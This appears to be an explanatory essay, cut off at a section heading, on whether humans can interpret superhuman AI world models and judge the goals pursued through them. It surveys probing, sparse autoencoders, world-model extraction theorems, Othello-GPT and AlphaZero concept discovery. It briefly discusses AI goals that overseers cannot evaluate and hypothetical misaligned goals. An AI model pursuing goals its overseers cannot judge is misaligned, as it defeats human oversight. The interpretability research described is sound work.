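# Whether humans can understand a superhuman AI's internal world model and judge the goals it pursues through it

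## What an internal world model is, and what it would mean for one to have no human analogue

An AI system's world model is the part that encodes how the system's environment is structured and how it changes, so that the system can predict outcomes. Engineers sometimes build one by hand. More often, a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on millions or billions of adjustable numbers) forms its own during training, and researchers then have to work out what that model contains. Some of these systems now outperform the best people at particular tasks in games, mathematics and computer security. Their world models may contain distinctions that people have no word for, and perhaps no concept of. If so, people may be unable to understand the model, or to tell what goal a system is pursuing when that goal refers to things that only the model contains.

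In *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, Zhu (2026) finds that researchers use the term "world model" loosely, applying it to video generators, learned simulators and much else. Zhu defines it broadly as a learned representation that captures aspects of an environment's structure, state or dynamics and so supports understanding, prediction or decisions.

### A chess program and four terms

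Chess-GPT is a network that receives only the list of moves in a chess game so far and predicts the next one. Adam Karvonen found in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) that it keeps track of the board internally. That internal board, together with whatever the network encodes about how each move changes it, is the network's world model.

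A *representation* is an internal pattern that reliably tracks something and that the system uses in its computation. In the chess program, it might be a pattern of activity that appears whenever a bishop stands on c4. If that pattern had no effect on any later step, it would be a by-product rather than a representation.

A *concept* is a distinction that an agent can use to solve a task and pass on to another agent. For example, chess players speak of "the bishop pair" when one side still has both its bishops, which is often an advantage. A coach can explain this to a pupil in a minute, and the pupil then plays better. *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025) similarly defines a concept as a unit of knowledge that is useful and contains nothing irrelevant. Its test is whether a second agent does better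 at a task after receiving the concept.

An *ontology* is the set of things and distinctions that an agent's world model uses to describe the world. A human player's chess ontology has pieces, squares, and the colours white and black, but a machine's can differ. According to *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (2024), researchers could read the board from chess-playing language models with simple linear methods only when they labelled the pieces "mine" and "yours", not "white" and "black". People understand that difference easily, but it shows that a network may divide up even a familiar domain differently from its observers. Goals can depend on an ontology too. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) points out that an agent's goal may refer to the states or entities of its own model, and may become undefined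 if the agent replaces that model.

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, turn the idea of a world model into something testable, though only for the current state of the world and not for the effects of actions. Write *w* for the true position on the board, α(*w*) for the move list that the network receives, and *f*₁ for the network's computation up to some layer. Let φ(*w*) be a simplified description of the position, such as what stands on each square. The layer contains a world model if some function *g* recovers that description from the layer's activity:

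*g*(*f*₁(α(*w*))) = φ(*w*)

This condition alone is too easy to satisfy, since one could pick any *g* and call the output a model. So Li and colleagues require both *g* and φ to come from classes of simple functions chosen beforehand. They also say that the network has *learned* the model only if no equally simple function could compute the same description directly from the input. Chess-GPT meets this second requirement because the board is not a linear function of the move list. Accurate predictions alone would not be enough, since a program could predict every tic-tac-toe board perfectly from a lookup table, and it seems unhelpful to say that the table models the game.

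The word "simple" is harder to define for most of the world than it is for chess. A chess position is an exact mathematical object, so "simple" can mean mathematically simple. For most of the world nobody has the mathematics, so Li and colleagues fall back on accepting descriptions that a person can reasonably understand. A search that uses this criterion can only find world models that have a human analogue.

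### Probes, interventions and sparse autoencoders

A *probe* is a simple classifier that a researcher trains to read a labelled property from a network's internal activity. To look for the bishop pair, the researcher labels many positions by whether White has both bishops, records the network's activity at one layer for each position, and fits a weighted sum of that activity to the labels. If the probe then classifies new positions correctly, the layer contains that information. Karvonen trained one probe for each square to tell whether it was empty or held one of 12 kinds of piece (six in each colour). *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* reports that linear probes on a chess model of this type reach 0.99 on an accuracy score whose maximum is 1. Because probes need labels, researchers can use them to find only properties they have already thought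 to look for.

Probing also leaves open whether the network uses the information. To test this, researchers use an *intervention*, in which they deliberately change the network's internal activity and check whether its behaviour changes as predicted. In the chess program, they might erase the internal trace of White's queen and check whether the program stops proposing queen moves. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes a test of this kind on Othello-GPT, a network trained on the board game Othello. Researchers pushed the representation of an empty square towards "occupied by the current player", and the network's move predictions shifted to fit the altered board, which is much stronger evidence that the network uses the information than a good probe score.

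A *sparse autoencoder* is a second network that splits the first one's activity into many features, few of them active at once. This is useful because networks use the same neurons for many unrelated things, which makes single neurons hard to interpret. The features come without labels, so researchers look at the inputs that activate each one most strongly and try to say what those inputs share. *Chessformer* (2026) applies a closely related method to Maia-3, a chess network, and extracts 8,192 features. It annotates the first 20 from each layer, in effect a random sample, and reports that they are highly interpretable. But Maia-3 is built to predict human moves, so we would expect its features to be familiar. A readable feature may also have very little effect on what the network computes, so interventions are needed here as well.

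These tools can locate a representation without showing what it means. *Xeno-Interpretability* (Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates *identification*, which means locating a representation and measuring its effects, from *interpretation*, which means saying what it stands for. Suppose a sparse autoencoder finds feature 4,117 in the chess program. Researchers have identified the feature if they can list the positions that activate it and show that strengthening it makes the program prefer slow rook manoeuvres. But if strong players study those positions and cannot say what they have in common, nobody has interpreted the feature.

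### What people have and what the machine has

Schut and colleagues draw two overlapping circles, H for the concepts and knowledge that people have and M for the machine's equivalent. The bishop pair is in the overlap, along with many other concepts. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues (2022) found that they could read many human concepts from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself, without any human games. H minus M contains the concepts that only people have, and M minus H contains those that only the machine has. As an example of M minus H, Schut and colleagues give the 37th move of the second Go game between the program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol, which startled Lee and the commentators.

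Pierucci and colleagues use the same letters but define H as a subset of M. M contains every distinction that a particular model represents and uses, and H is the part that people can adequately relate to their own concepts. They call the rest of M xeno-representations.

This second picture leaves out human concepts that the machine lacks, as its proponents acknowledge. The omission may be harmless when studying a network's internals, but it matters when judging goals, because things could obviously go wrong if a machine has no representation of something people care about.

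The two papers also disagree about what M minus H contains. Schut and colleagues count a concept as machine-only if people do not have it yet, and they regard teaching as a way of enlarging H. Pierucci and colleagues are stricter, and treat a new combination of familiar parts as still within human reach, because someone who has never heard of a mermaid can understand one immediately. An original chess plan that recombines known ideas would then arguably belong to H before anyone had learned it. A machine teaching people something new is therefore evidence for M minus H as Schut and colleagues define it, but hardly any evidence for the xeno-representations of Pierucci and colleagues.

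### Three grades of unfamiliarity

Some machine concepts are new to humans but learnable. In one position, AlphaZero moved its queen away from a promising attack on the king to regroup on the other side of the board. Most players would have continued the attack, but grandmasters who studied plans like this one seemed to get better at finding them. *The Paradox of Collective Certainty in Science* (2024) calls machine-made hypotheses of this sort "cultural alien", meaning unfamiliar but understandable to a human scientist.

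People could state other concepts in full but never hold them in mind. Chess endgame tablebases, for example, list the result of best play for every position with only a few pieces left. Anyone can look up an entry, but nobody can memorize the whole table, and for many entries no known rule is shorter than the table itself. A trained network might similarly sort positions by a criterion made of ten thousand small conditions, each simple on its own.

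The most extreme possibility, which is hypothetical, is a concept that human concepts cannot express at all. Pierucci and colleagues imagine a model that treats several apparently unrelated internal states as interchangeable. In chess terms, researchers could swap the internal activity for one position with that for another without affecting the program's later play. They could map the whole family of such positions, but no human description would explain why those positions belong together. Pierucci and colleagues offer this and their other examples as illustrations, not findings.

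It would be hard to establish that a concept is inexpressible. Experts who fail to describe a representation this year may succeed next year, which would show that the concept was learnable all along. The line between inexpressible and oversized concepts is also blurry, because a network on real hardware has a finite number of states, so in principle a long enough list describes any distinction it makes. "Inexpressible" can therefore only mean that no description exists in human *concepts*, rather than no description at all.

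### Four things that "alien" can mean

Writers on AI use the word "alien" for several properties, and a system can have one of them without the others.

The mildest way for an AI to differ from humans is to have an unusual profile of abilities. Pachocki (2026), chief scientist of the AI company OpenAI, argues in *An Alien Mind* that machine intelligence comes from a fundamentally different process than human intelligence and is not directly comparable to it. The philosophers Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* that AI systems are likely to combine superhuman performance in some domains with subhuman performance in others, and to make errors that few people would make. An AI can have an unusual profile because it draws distinctions that humans don't. Chilson and Schwitzgebel discuss image classifiers that mislabel subtly altered pictures,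 and cite a 2019 study by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues which argues that the classifiers are responding consistently to features of the data that humans cannot see. But an unusual profile doesn't always indicate unfamiliar concepts, since a calculator has a very unusual profile and uses no concepts that are mysterious to us.

Alien *goals* are different from alien world models. A chess program that tried to keep its pawns on the board for as long as possible, whether it won or lost, would have a bizarre goal that any beginner could state. Much of the discussion of misaligned AI concerns goals like this, which conflict with what people want but which people can fully describe.

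Other ideas are unlikely to occur to people. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) train one model to score whether a combination of research ideas is coherent and another to score whether existing researchers are likely to think of it. They then pick combinations that score high on the first and low on the second. Once someone writes such an idea down, scientists can assess it like any other proposal.

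The strongest of the four meanings, which Pierucci and colleagues distinguish from the other three, is a concept that people cannot form. Only this meaning implies that something is permanently beyond human understanding. It also has the least evidence behind it, and findings about strange abilities or surprising ideas are not evidence for it.

### Where machines are superhuman in late 2026

"Superhuman" means better than the best people at a stated task, and AI has reached that level on many tasks but not on others. Chess programs have outplayed world champions since the late 1990s. In September 2026 Pachocki described OpenAI's models as becoming superhuman at breaking in and out of computer systems. This is a company insider's judgement, though it runs against the company's commercial interest. In mathematics, as Pierucci and colleagues recount, an OpenAI model disproved a long-standing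 conjecture linked to Paul Erdős's unit-distance problem in 2026, and in September the company announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which awards the prizes, called the problem "apparently settled" while its formal evaluation continued. These results on particular problems do not show superiority at mathematics in general. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, writing in February, name reliable reading of everyday visual scenes and feats of manual dexterity as things that people do effortlessly and machines do not. Pachocki adds that current training improves easily measured abilities faster than others.

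None of these achievements proves that M minus H contains anything. Schut and colleagues note that a machine may surpass people through sheer computing power, through new ways of reasoning over existing human knowledge, or through knowledge that people lack. A program that searched twenty moves ahead using only textbook concepts would beat every grandmaster without using any concept they didn't already know.

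### Understanding the model and judging the goal

A club player facing a top chess program cannot say why it just moved its rook, but can predict with confidence how the game will end, because the program aims at checkmate, a concept both sides share. The player knows the program's goal while understanding little of its world model.

Now suppose the program aims instead for an arrangement of pieces that its world model picks out and that lies in M minus H. The player might learn a lot about the internal board, and even predict many of the moves, but still be unable to tell whether the program was succeeding or whether its success would be welcome.

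Whether people can understand a machine's world model is a separate question from whether they can anticipate and judge the goals it pursues through that model. Understanding the model depends on which of the machine's concepts lie outside H, how far outside they lie, and whether teaching or translation can bring them in. Anticipating and judging the goals depends on what people can foresee, and what they can fairly approve or reject, when a goal is stated in the machine's own terms. Progress on understanding would help with judgement, but Pierucci and colleagues doubt that people can always wait for it, because people may have to test and constrain some internal structures before anyone can say what those structures mean.

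## How a world model is detected and extracted

An observer can learn about a system's world model from its choices alone, or by reading and changing its internal activity. The first method has a mathematical guarantee, though it covers less than it may seem to. The second can get closer to the terms the system actually uses, but what researchers find depends heavily on what they decide to look for.

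### Recovering a model from choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that any agent able to pursue a wide enough range of goals must have learned an accurate model of its environment, and that an observer can recover this model from the agent's choices. The paper defines a world model as the probability *P* that taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s′*, for every *s*, *a* and *s′*. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition leaves out these probabilities.

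The proof assumes that the environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, that the agent can get from any state to any other, and that the probabilities of moving between states stay fixed over time. It also assumes that the agent sees the whole state and never chooses actions at random. The observer can give the agent any goal built by chaining simple instructions in order, such as "reach this state eventually" or "be in this state at the next step", and can join chains with "or". The depth *d* of a goal is the number of instructions in its longest chain.

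The agent does not have to be perfect. Its failure rate δ measures how far it may fall short: for every goal up to depth *d*, its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best chance that any agent could have. The observer's estimate *P̂* then satisfies

|*P̂* − *P*| ≤ √( 2*P*(1 − *P*) / ((*d* − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The estimate gets better as the agent becomes more reliable or can handle longer chains. If the true probability is 0.7 and the agent is perfect, the error is at most about 0.14 at depth 21 and 0.02 at depth 1,001. Even an agent that usually fails must have an accurate model if it meets the standard on long enough chains. Richens and colleagues point out that rare events are an exception, because an agent can meet the standard even if its estimate of how often an unlikely event happens is off by a large factor.

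### A worked example with ten trials

Suppose a robot can push a stiff door, and each push opens it with probability 0.7. The observer doesn't know this number, but can give the robot goals. For one such goal, the robot raises an arm and then pushes the door ten times, with the door closed before each push. It succeeds if it raised its left arm and the door opens at most *k* times, or if it raised its right arm and the door opens more than *k* times.

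The robot cannot change how often a push works, so its best option is to back the likelier outcome, and the arm it raises shows which outcome that is. The observer then repeats the offer with different values of *k*. This version of the construction follows *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026). It has depth 21 because the goal needs one instruction for the arm and two for each push.

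The number of openings in ten pushes follows a binomial distribution, which gives these chances of success:

| *k* | Door opens at most *k* times | Door opens more than *k* times | A perfect robot raises |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4.7% | 95.3% | right arm |
| 5 | 15.0% | 85.0% | right arm |
| 6 | 35.0% | 65.0% | right arm |
| 7 | 61.7% | 38.3% | left arm |
| 8 | 85.1% | 14.9% | left arm |

The robot switches arms at *k* = 7, so the observer can infer that seven is the median number of openings in ten pushes and estimate the probability as 7/10. A perfect robot would switch at the same point for any true probability between about 0.65 and 0.74, so the observer would need more than ten pushes to narrow the estimate further.

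An unreliable robot often gives the same answer. At *k* = 7 the worse option has 62% of the better option's chance of success, so a robot with a failure rate below 0.38 cannot choose it. With a failure rate of 0.5, the robot might switch at any *k* from 6 to 8, so the observer would still learn roughly how stiff the door is.

This only works for agents that can plan beyond the next step. Richens and colleagues show that even a perfect agent reveals nothing useful about the probabilities of outcomes if it optimizes only for the immediate result of its first action. Its choices might show that pushing works better than pulling, but not whether pushing works 70% of the time or 20%.

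They also extracted world models from trained agents that violated the theorem's competence assumption, sometimes badly. The recovered models were still accurate, and their average error fell as the agents learned to handle deeper goals.

### Agents that randomize or see only part of the world

Real agents often choose partly at random and rarely see everything that matters. Cifuentes extends the theorem to both cases. The extension also covers less general agents because it needs only goals that offer a choice between two options, not every goal up to a given depth.

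Randomness makes the guarantee weaker. The failure rate now has to be below one half, because a robot that tossed a coin to decide which arm to raise would get, on average, at least half the best possible chance of success on every offer while knowing nothing about the door. Only an agent that does better has to reveal anything. For a perfect agent and ten pushes, randomness raises the guaranteed error from about 0.14 to about 0.32, although the error still shrinks towards zero as the number of pushes increases.

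### What the extraction leaves out

To use this method, the observer has to write the goals, which requires naming the states first. The method then returns a table of probabilities linking "door closed" to "door open", because those are the states the observer chose. The robot might predict the door's behaviour from hinge friction, a memorized list of past pushes, or some quantity that no engineer has thought of. If its choices were the same in each case, the extracted table would be the same too.

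The theorem therefore guarantees that we can recover a competent agent's predictions about the states we name, however strange its internals are. That seems quite valuable, since people care about many states they can name. But the theorem cannot show whether the machine has any concepts that humans lack (the set M minus H). This is still true under partial observation, because the observer still supplies the list of states.

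The method also assumes that the agent pursues whatever goal it receives. Richens and colleagues contrast it with planning, which works out a policy (a rule for choosing actions) from a world model and a goal, and with inverse reinforcement learning, which works out the goal from a policy and a world model. Their method works out the world model from a policy and a goal. Each approach needs two of the three to find the third, so an observer who knows neither a system's actual goal nor its world model can't use this theorem alone to find both.

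### Othello and the choice of labels

Researchers have to examine a network's internals to learn which terms it uses, and their own terms can hinder them. The best-known example is Othello-GPT. In *Emergent World Representations*, Kenneth Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained it on lists of Othello moves without giving it a board or the rules. After training on about 20 million randomly generated games, it predicted an illegal move about once in 10,000 attempts.

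They then trained probes to read each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes, which take only a weighted sum of the network's activity, got about a fifth of the squares wrong, while probes with an extra layer of computation got fewer than 2% wrong. The network seemed to represent the board, but in a nonlinear way.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) relabelled each disc according to whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent. With the new labels, linear probes predicted the state of the board from the later layers with about 99% accuracy.

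This makes sense because the network predicts moves for both players, and a legal move for either player must trap a line of the opponent's discs between two of that player's own. A network that represents discs as "mine" and "theirs" can use the same procedure on every turn.

The colours are hard to recover from that representation. A disc is black if it is "mine" and Black is to move, or if it is "theirs" and White is to move. No weighted sum of whose disc it is and whose turn it is can compute this condition, but a probe with an extra layer can. The more powerful probes had apparently been converting "mine" and "theirs" into black and white, which made it easy to miss that the network represented the board differently from the researchers.

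In this case the right labels were familiar words, and researchers found them within months. If the network had divided the board by a distinction that had no name, probably nobody would have thought to try it.

### Good directions from a bad map

A network can also produce excellent outputs without having a coherent world model. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York City. The networks almost always proposed legal turns and could usually find a valid route between two points. Probes could also identify the current intersection from the networks' internal activity with over 90% accuracy.

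Vafa and colleagues then tested whether the networks' predictions were consistent with any single map. If two routes end at the same intersection and have the same destination, the same onward turns should be possible after both. A network with a good map should also be able to tell apart routes that end at different intersections. The networks, especially those trained on efficient routes, often failed these tests. When the researchers reconstructed street maps from the networks' outputs, they found streets that don't exist, some running over others in physically impossible ways.

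The bad maps caused errors when something went wrong on the journey. Vafa reports that closing 1% of the streets cut one network's accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. Networks trained on random routes had better maps than those trained on efficient ones, probably because they had seen many more of the unusual situations a driver could end up in.

These findings are consistent with the theorem of Richens and colleagues, which applies to agents that stay competent across a wide range of goals. A network that gets lost after one detour is not such an agent. But the study shows that it is risky to infer a world model from ordinary performance or from a successful probe. Vafa and several co-authors have since raised the same doubt about networks trained on planetary orbits.

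### Why familiar concepts keep turning up

Interpretability researchers have found representations of sentiment, location, truth, refusal and many other familiar concepts inside language models. Pierucci and colleagues ask why a network's internal representations look so much like a human vocabulary when it could organize information in many other ways. They call this a "Fermi paradox of distributional semantics", after Enrico Fermi's question about why we see no sign of extraterrestrial life.

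Researchers mostly search for things they can name, whether they use probes or other methods. One method for image networks compares each unit with a fixed list of objects, materials and colours. Another method starts from a written description of a personality trait and finds the direction in a model's activity that corresponds to it.

Sparse autoencoders need no labels, but researchers commonly judge them by whether people can make sense of the features they produce. Newer methods that turn internal activity into sentences also rely on human concepts, since a sentence can only use existing words.

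The concepts that these methods find may well be real. Language models learn mostly from human writing, so we should expect them to share many of our concepts. But finding those concepts doesn't show that the network has few others. If a team searches a network for 500 human concepts and finds 450, it still knows almost nothing about what fraction of the network's concepts humans share.

### Finding a representation before interpreting it

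Pierucci and colleagues propose reversing the usual order, so that researchers start with the network's structure and ask about meaning only at the end.

Researchers first look for a stable structure inside the network, which could be a direction in its activity, a cluster, or a more complicated shape such as a curved surface. The structure should recur across different prompts and datasets, and ideally more than one method should find it. Researchers also need to be able to say exactly how to locate it again.

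Researchers then test whether the structure affects the network's behaviour. They might strengthen it, or replace it with a suitable reference value, and measure what changes. Zero is not necessarily suitable, because zero activity may not mean that the represented property is absent. The behaviour they measure could be ordinary, such as whether the model refuses a request, or odd, such as whether the first and fifteenth words of a reply both contain the letter "a", provided that they define it precisely.

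This test needs controls, because almost any large disturbance will change a network's output. Pierucci and colleagues suggest comparing the intervention with random changes of the same size, and checking that the effect isn't just a general loss of fluency. They also want researchers to look for candidate structures in one set of data and test them on another, with the method fixed in advance, because anyone who tries thousands of structures against thousands of possible effects will find some striking matches by chance.

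If the effect survives, researchers can map which other representations are close to the structure, what transforms one into another, and what happens in between. They try to say what the structure means only after this mapping. It becomes a serious candidate for a xeno-representation if its effects stay stable but every attempted description of it is weak or inconsistent.

This is still a proposal, and its examples are hypothetical. In one, a single feature responds to a deceptive promise, a musical cadence that resolves unexpectedly, an exception that changes the meaning of a legal rule, and a late branch that changes the result of a computer program. "Violated expectation" roughly describes all four, but the imagined network tracks something more precise.

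The final step, interpreting the structure, seems to be the weakest. Researchers can measure whether a structure is stable and whether it affects behaviour, but whether they fail to interpret it depends partly on who tries and how hard they try.

### The claim that most neurons are readable

In October 2026, Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, published the essay *Neural Networks are Already Clean*. He argues that most neurons in modern language models each track one central concept that people can understand, and that earlier researchers, himself included, misread the evidence. *I Can See Everything*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes the essay at length.

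Researchers had long known that many neurons respond to several seemingly unrelated things, which they call polysemanticity. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network has more things to represent than it has neurons, so it uses the same neurons to represent unrelated things. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* stresses that this explanation is different from the observation itself.

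The standard example of a polysemantic neuron was one in InceptionV1, an image-recognition network, that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. AISafety.info's introductory article *what are polysemantic neurons* gave the accepted view that, as far as anyone could tell, the neuron was not responding to a feature that cats and cars share.

Cammarata looked at the images again and saw a V shape. This description is more convincing than a label that covers only the original images, because it also fits new ones. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that the neuron also responds to V-shaped flames and fox faces, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to pool tables but not to a dobermann's face, which should count against "cat, dog or car" as a description.

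This neuron might have looked like a promising candidate if anyone had run Pierucci and colleagues' protocol on it a few years ago. It was easy to locate, and the people who knew it best had failed to find a unifying description, even though the concept they were missing was a simple shape.

Cammarata thinks that most apparent mixing has a similar explanation, which he calls recursive generalization: a neuron learns one pattern and then comes to respond to related ones. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Another responded to "pr", to some Bengali text, and to web addresses in an encoded form. When he decoded the addresses, he found words containing "pr".

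Some independent work supports the idea that researchers have overestimated how much neurons mix unrelated concepts. Ait Hou and Hwa (2026), in *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, point out that standard measures treat a neuron as mixing concepts if it responds to both "lender" and "riverside". But both are meanings of "bank", so the neuron may just be responding to that word.

Cammarata also offers broader estimates. In 2023, while at OpenAI, he could interpret only 1.7% of the 307,200 neurons in the language model GPT-2 XL. He now reckons that about 70% of a random sample of 500 have one main meaning. For Qwen3-32B, a much newer model, his preliminary estimate is that about 90% of neuron "poles" have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% remain unexplained. (A neuron's activity can be positive or negative, and he counts each direction as a pole.)

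Mowshowitz warns against reading the figures as a jump from 1.7% to 90%, since they come from different models and methods. The technical paper meant to support the language-model results had not appeared when IBTimes UK reported on the essay, and Cammarata calls his view a working hypothesis.

Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind and co-wrote the second Othello study, found the work interesting but not a big change to the overall picture. He thinks Cammarata defines a single meaning too loosely, and that several of his examples still look like mixtures. This objection matters a lot for the percentages because, given enough freedom, a clever person or an AI assistant can find a phrase that covers almost any collection of things. The share of neurons counted as "readable" therefore depends on how strictly someone checks that the phrase predicts new cases.

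*The 'strong' feature hypothesis could be wrong* raises the more general doubt that, even if a network's computation breaks down neatly into basic variables, many of them might not correspond to concepts people find especially interpretable. Cammarata's own account leaves some room for this. In a passage quoted in Hyperdimensional's *The Beauty of Something Grown*, he says he no longer thinks of neurons as "human-shaped nouns" but more as gates that control what passes through the network. Asking which object a neuron stands for may therefore be another case of using the wrong labels.

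If Cammarata is broadly right, people will be able to learn many unfamiliar machine concepts. He describes one neuron that tracks a sense of righteousness when a bargain purchase works out better than the expensive alternative. English has no word for this feeling, but anyone can understand it from the description.

Someone could understand each neuron without understanding the network. Nanda worries that a neuron for pointed objects could mean something quite different, and possibly dangerous, when it is active together with a neuron for socks. GPT-2 XL has about 47 billion possible pairs of neurons, and even more possible larger groups. Most of those pairs probably mean nothing, but a complete list of what each neuron does wouldn't show which pairs matter. A concept spread across thousands of neurons could also be too large for anyone to hold in mind, even if each neuron is readable.

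## Games: what superhuman players know that people do not

Chess and Go are good places to look for concepts that only a machine has, because people can check whether a strange move works. They can play the position out many times or, in chess endings with seven pieces or fewer, look up the correct result. People have also studied chess for centuries, so researchers have a fairly clear idea of what H, the set of human concepts, contains.

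### Human concepts in a self-taught program

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself. Its neural network takes in a position and produces a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the final result. A search procedure uses these outputs to explore possible continuations, and the program chooses its move based on what the search finds.

In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath and colleagues used linear probes to look for human concepts in the network. They took many of the concepts from Stockfish 8, a conventional chess engine whose programmers had written formulas for concepts such as king safety and mobility. They added 116 of their own. For each concept, they trained separate probes at every layer and at many stages of AlphaZero's training to see when the concept appeared and how deep in the network.

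Many of the concepts appeared during training, in a sensible order. The network's estimates of the game's result began to reflect material (which side has more valuable pieces) and space after about 2,000 of the million training steps. King safety, threats and mobility had little influence until about 32,000 steps. By 128,000 steps, the relative values of the pieces were close to those beginners learn.

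The former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, a co-author, saw a similar order in the program's games before he knew the other results. The version trained for 16,000 steps lost to the one trained for 32,000 because it misjudged material. Later versions differed mainly in how well they handled king safety and attacks.

AlphaZero's opening play developed less like human play. Its first-move preferences started evenly spread over all 20 legal moves and narrowed until they were about as varied as an even choice among seven. Recorded human first moves instead became more varied, from the equivalent of barely more than one option before 1800 to nearly four by the late twentieth century.

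Separate training runs also produced networks that favored different moves. In one famous opening position, the networks from two of four runs gave one reply a probability of about 90%, and the other two gave a different reply nearly as much. Many players today consider the two moves equally good. A difference between one trained network and human players may therefore be an accident of that training run rather than evidence of knowledge that people lack.

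The later layers remained largely unexplained. For most concepts, the probes stopped improving about halfway through the network. McGrath and colleagues concluded that the later layers were either selecting moves or computing something that wasn't on their list of concepts. Stockfish's scores for threats and material became harder to read from parts of the network as AlphaZero got stronger. The researchers also split the later layers' activity into components without using labels, but they could not explain most of them.

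If AlphaZero has concepts that people lack, the later layers are an obvious place to look for them, although an unexplained component could also be a routine step in choosing a move. AlphaZero may also make little use of some concepts that people can identify in it. For example, the early layers contained information about Stockfish's "imbalance" score, but that score had almost no influence on AlphaZero's evaluations.

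### Extracting a concept from the search

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, who include several of the same researchers, searched the later layers for concepts in M minus H. The 2023 preprint of their study, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, discusses more of the chess positions than the 2025 journal version.

Their method starts from AlphaZero's search, which explores many continuations of a position and ends up preferring one. The researchers pair this line of play with another that AlphaZero rated clearly lower, and assume that some concept explains the choice. For example, the preferred line might make White's pieces steadily more active. If so, there may be a direction in the network's activations that tracks how active the pieces are, and the preferred line should score at least as high along it as the other line at every step.

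Write *v* for this direction, *z*⁺ₜ for the activity of one layer at step *t* of the preferred line, and *z*⁻ₜ for the activity at the same step of the worse line. The method looks for the *v* that solves

minimize ‖*v*‖₁ such that *v* · *z*⁺ₜ ≥ *v* · *z*⁻ₜ for every step *t*

Here ‖*v*‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of *v*'s entries. Keeping it small pushes most entries to zero, so the concept uses only a small part of a layer that contains 16,384 numbers. (An all-zero *v* would satisfy these conditions as written, so the working version presumably requires some minimum gap.) The problem is convex, so a solution that is better than all nearby alternatives is also the best overall, and standard software can find it.

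If the preferred line is good because it avoids something, the researchers reverse the inequality. They also add other worse lines, including some that branch off a few moves later, which makes *v* less likely to mix several concepts.

They checked the method on concepts people already have. For strategic themes from a chess test suite, the directions they found satisfied the conditions on about 92% of new examples. They then found that pushing the network's activity along the direction for a theme could help the network solve puzzles on that theme.

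### Filtering for useful and new concepts

Many of the directions this procedure finds are familiar or apply to only one position, so the researchers used positions where the finished AlphaZero and a slightly weaker version from earlier in training chose different moves. Whatever explained the difference must have come late in training, when the program was already very strong.

They then tested whether another network could learn each concept. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the finished one on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained the student to copy the finished program on some of those positions and tested it on the rest. Students trained on a concept's positions improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This test eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

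To test for novelty, the researchers ran positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's games through the same network. The two sets of positions were about equally varied as inputs, but at layer 19 AlphaZero's produced activity in 8,269 independent directions and the grandmasters' in 7,857. The researchers kept a concept only if they could reconstruct it more accurately from the main directions in AlphaZero's games than from those in human games. This removed another 27.1%, leaving fewer than 2% of candidates after both filters.

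The novelty filter compares the positions that arise in two sets of games, as AlphaZero's network represents them, so it doesn't directly show that people lack a concept. A grandmaster might know an idea well but avoid it because it is too risky against a human opponent. The idea would then be rare in human games but still part of human knowledge (H).

### The queen retreat and the grandmasters' scores

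The queen retreat mentioned earlier comes from one of the resulting puzzles. White's queen and rooks are aimed at Black's weakened king, and the usual choice would be to capture on h5 with a rook (Rxh5). AlphaZero instead moves the queen back to c1 (Qc1) so that it can go to c4.

White cannot break through with the natural-looking attack. According to Schut and colleagues, AlphaZero's plan is the only one that keeps an advantage. A grandmaster who analysed the position chose Rxh5 and thought it would only equalize. The researchers describe the concept roughly as manoeuvring pieces across the whole board, but warn that any such label oversimplifies it.

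In another puzzle, the grandmaster's and AlphaZero's choices differed much less. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, a sensible developing move. AlphaZero first played the bishop to g5, provoking Black into advancing a pawn to h6, and only then retreated it to e3. White can later sacrifice the queen, which loses without that pawn move but leaves White better with the pawn on h6, because Black's king is exposed.

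Four leading players took the test: Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each had two hours to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's analysis of those puzzles for an hour and spent two hours on new puzzles that illustrated the same concepts. The researchers never labelled the concepts. They counted an answer as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move, unless the player's comments showed that the reasoning was wrong.

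| Grandmaster (anonymous) | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together, the players went from 13 correct answers out of 52 to 24 out of 51. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, did equally well on three and got worse on two.

### Did the grandmasters learn new concepts?

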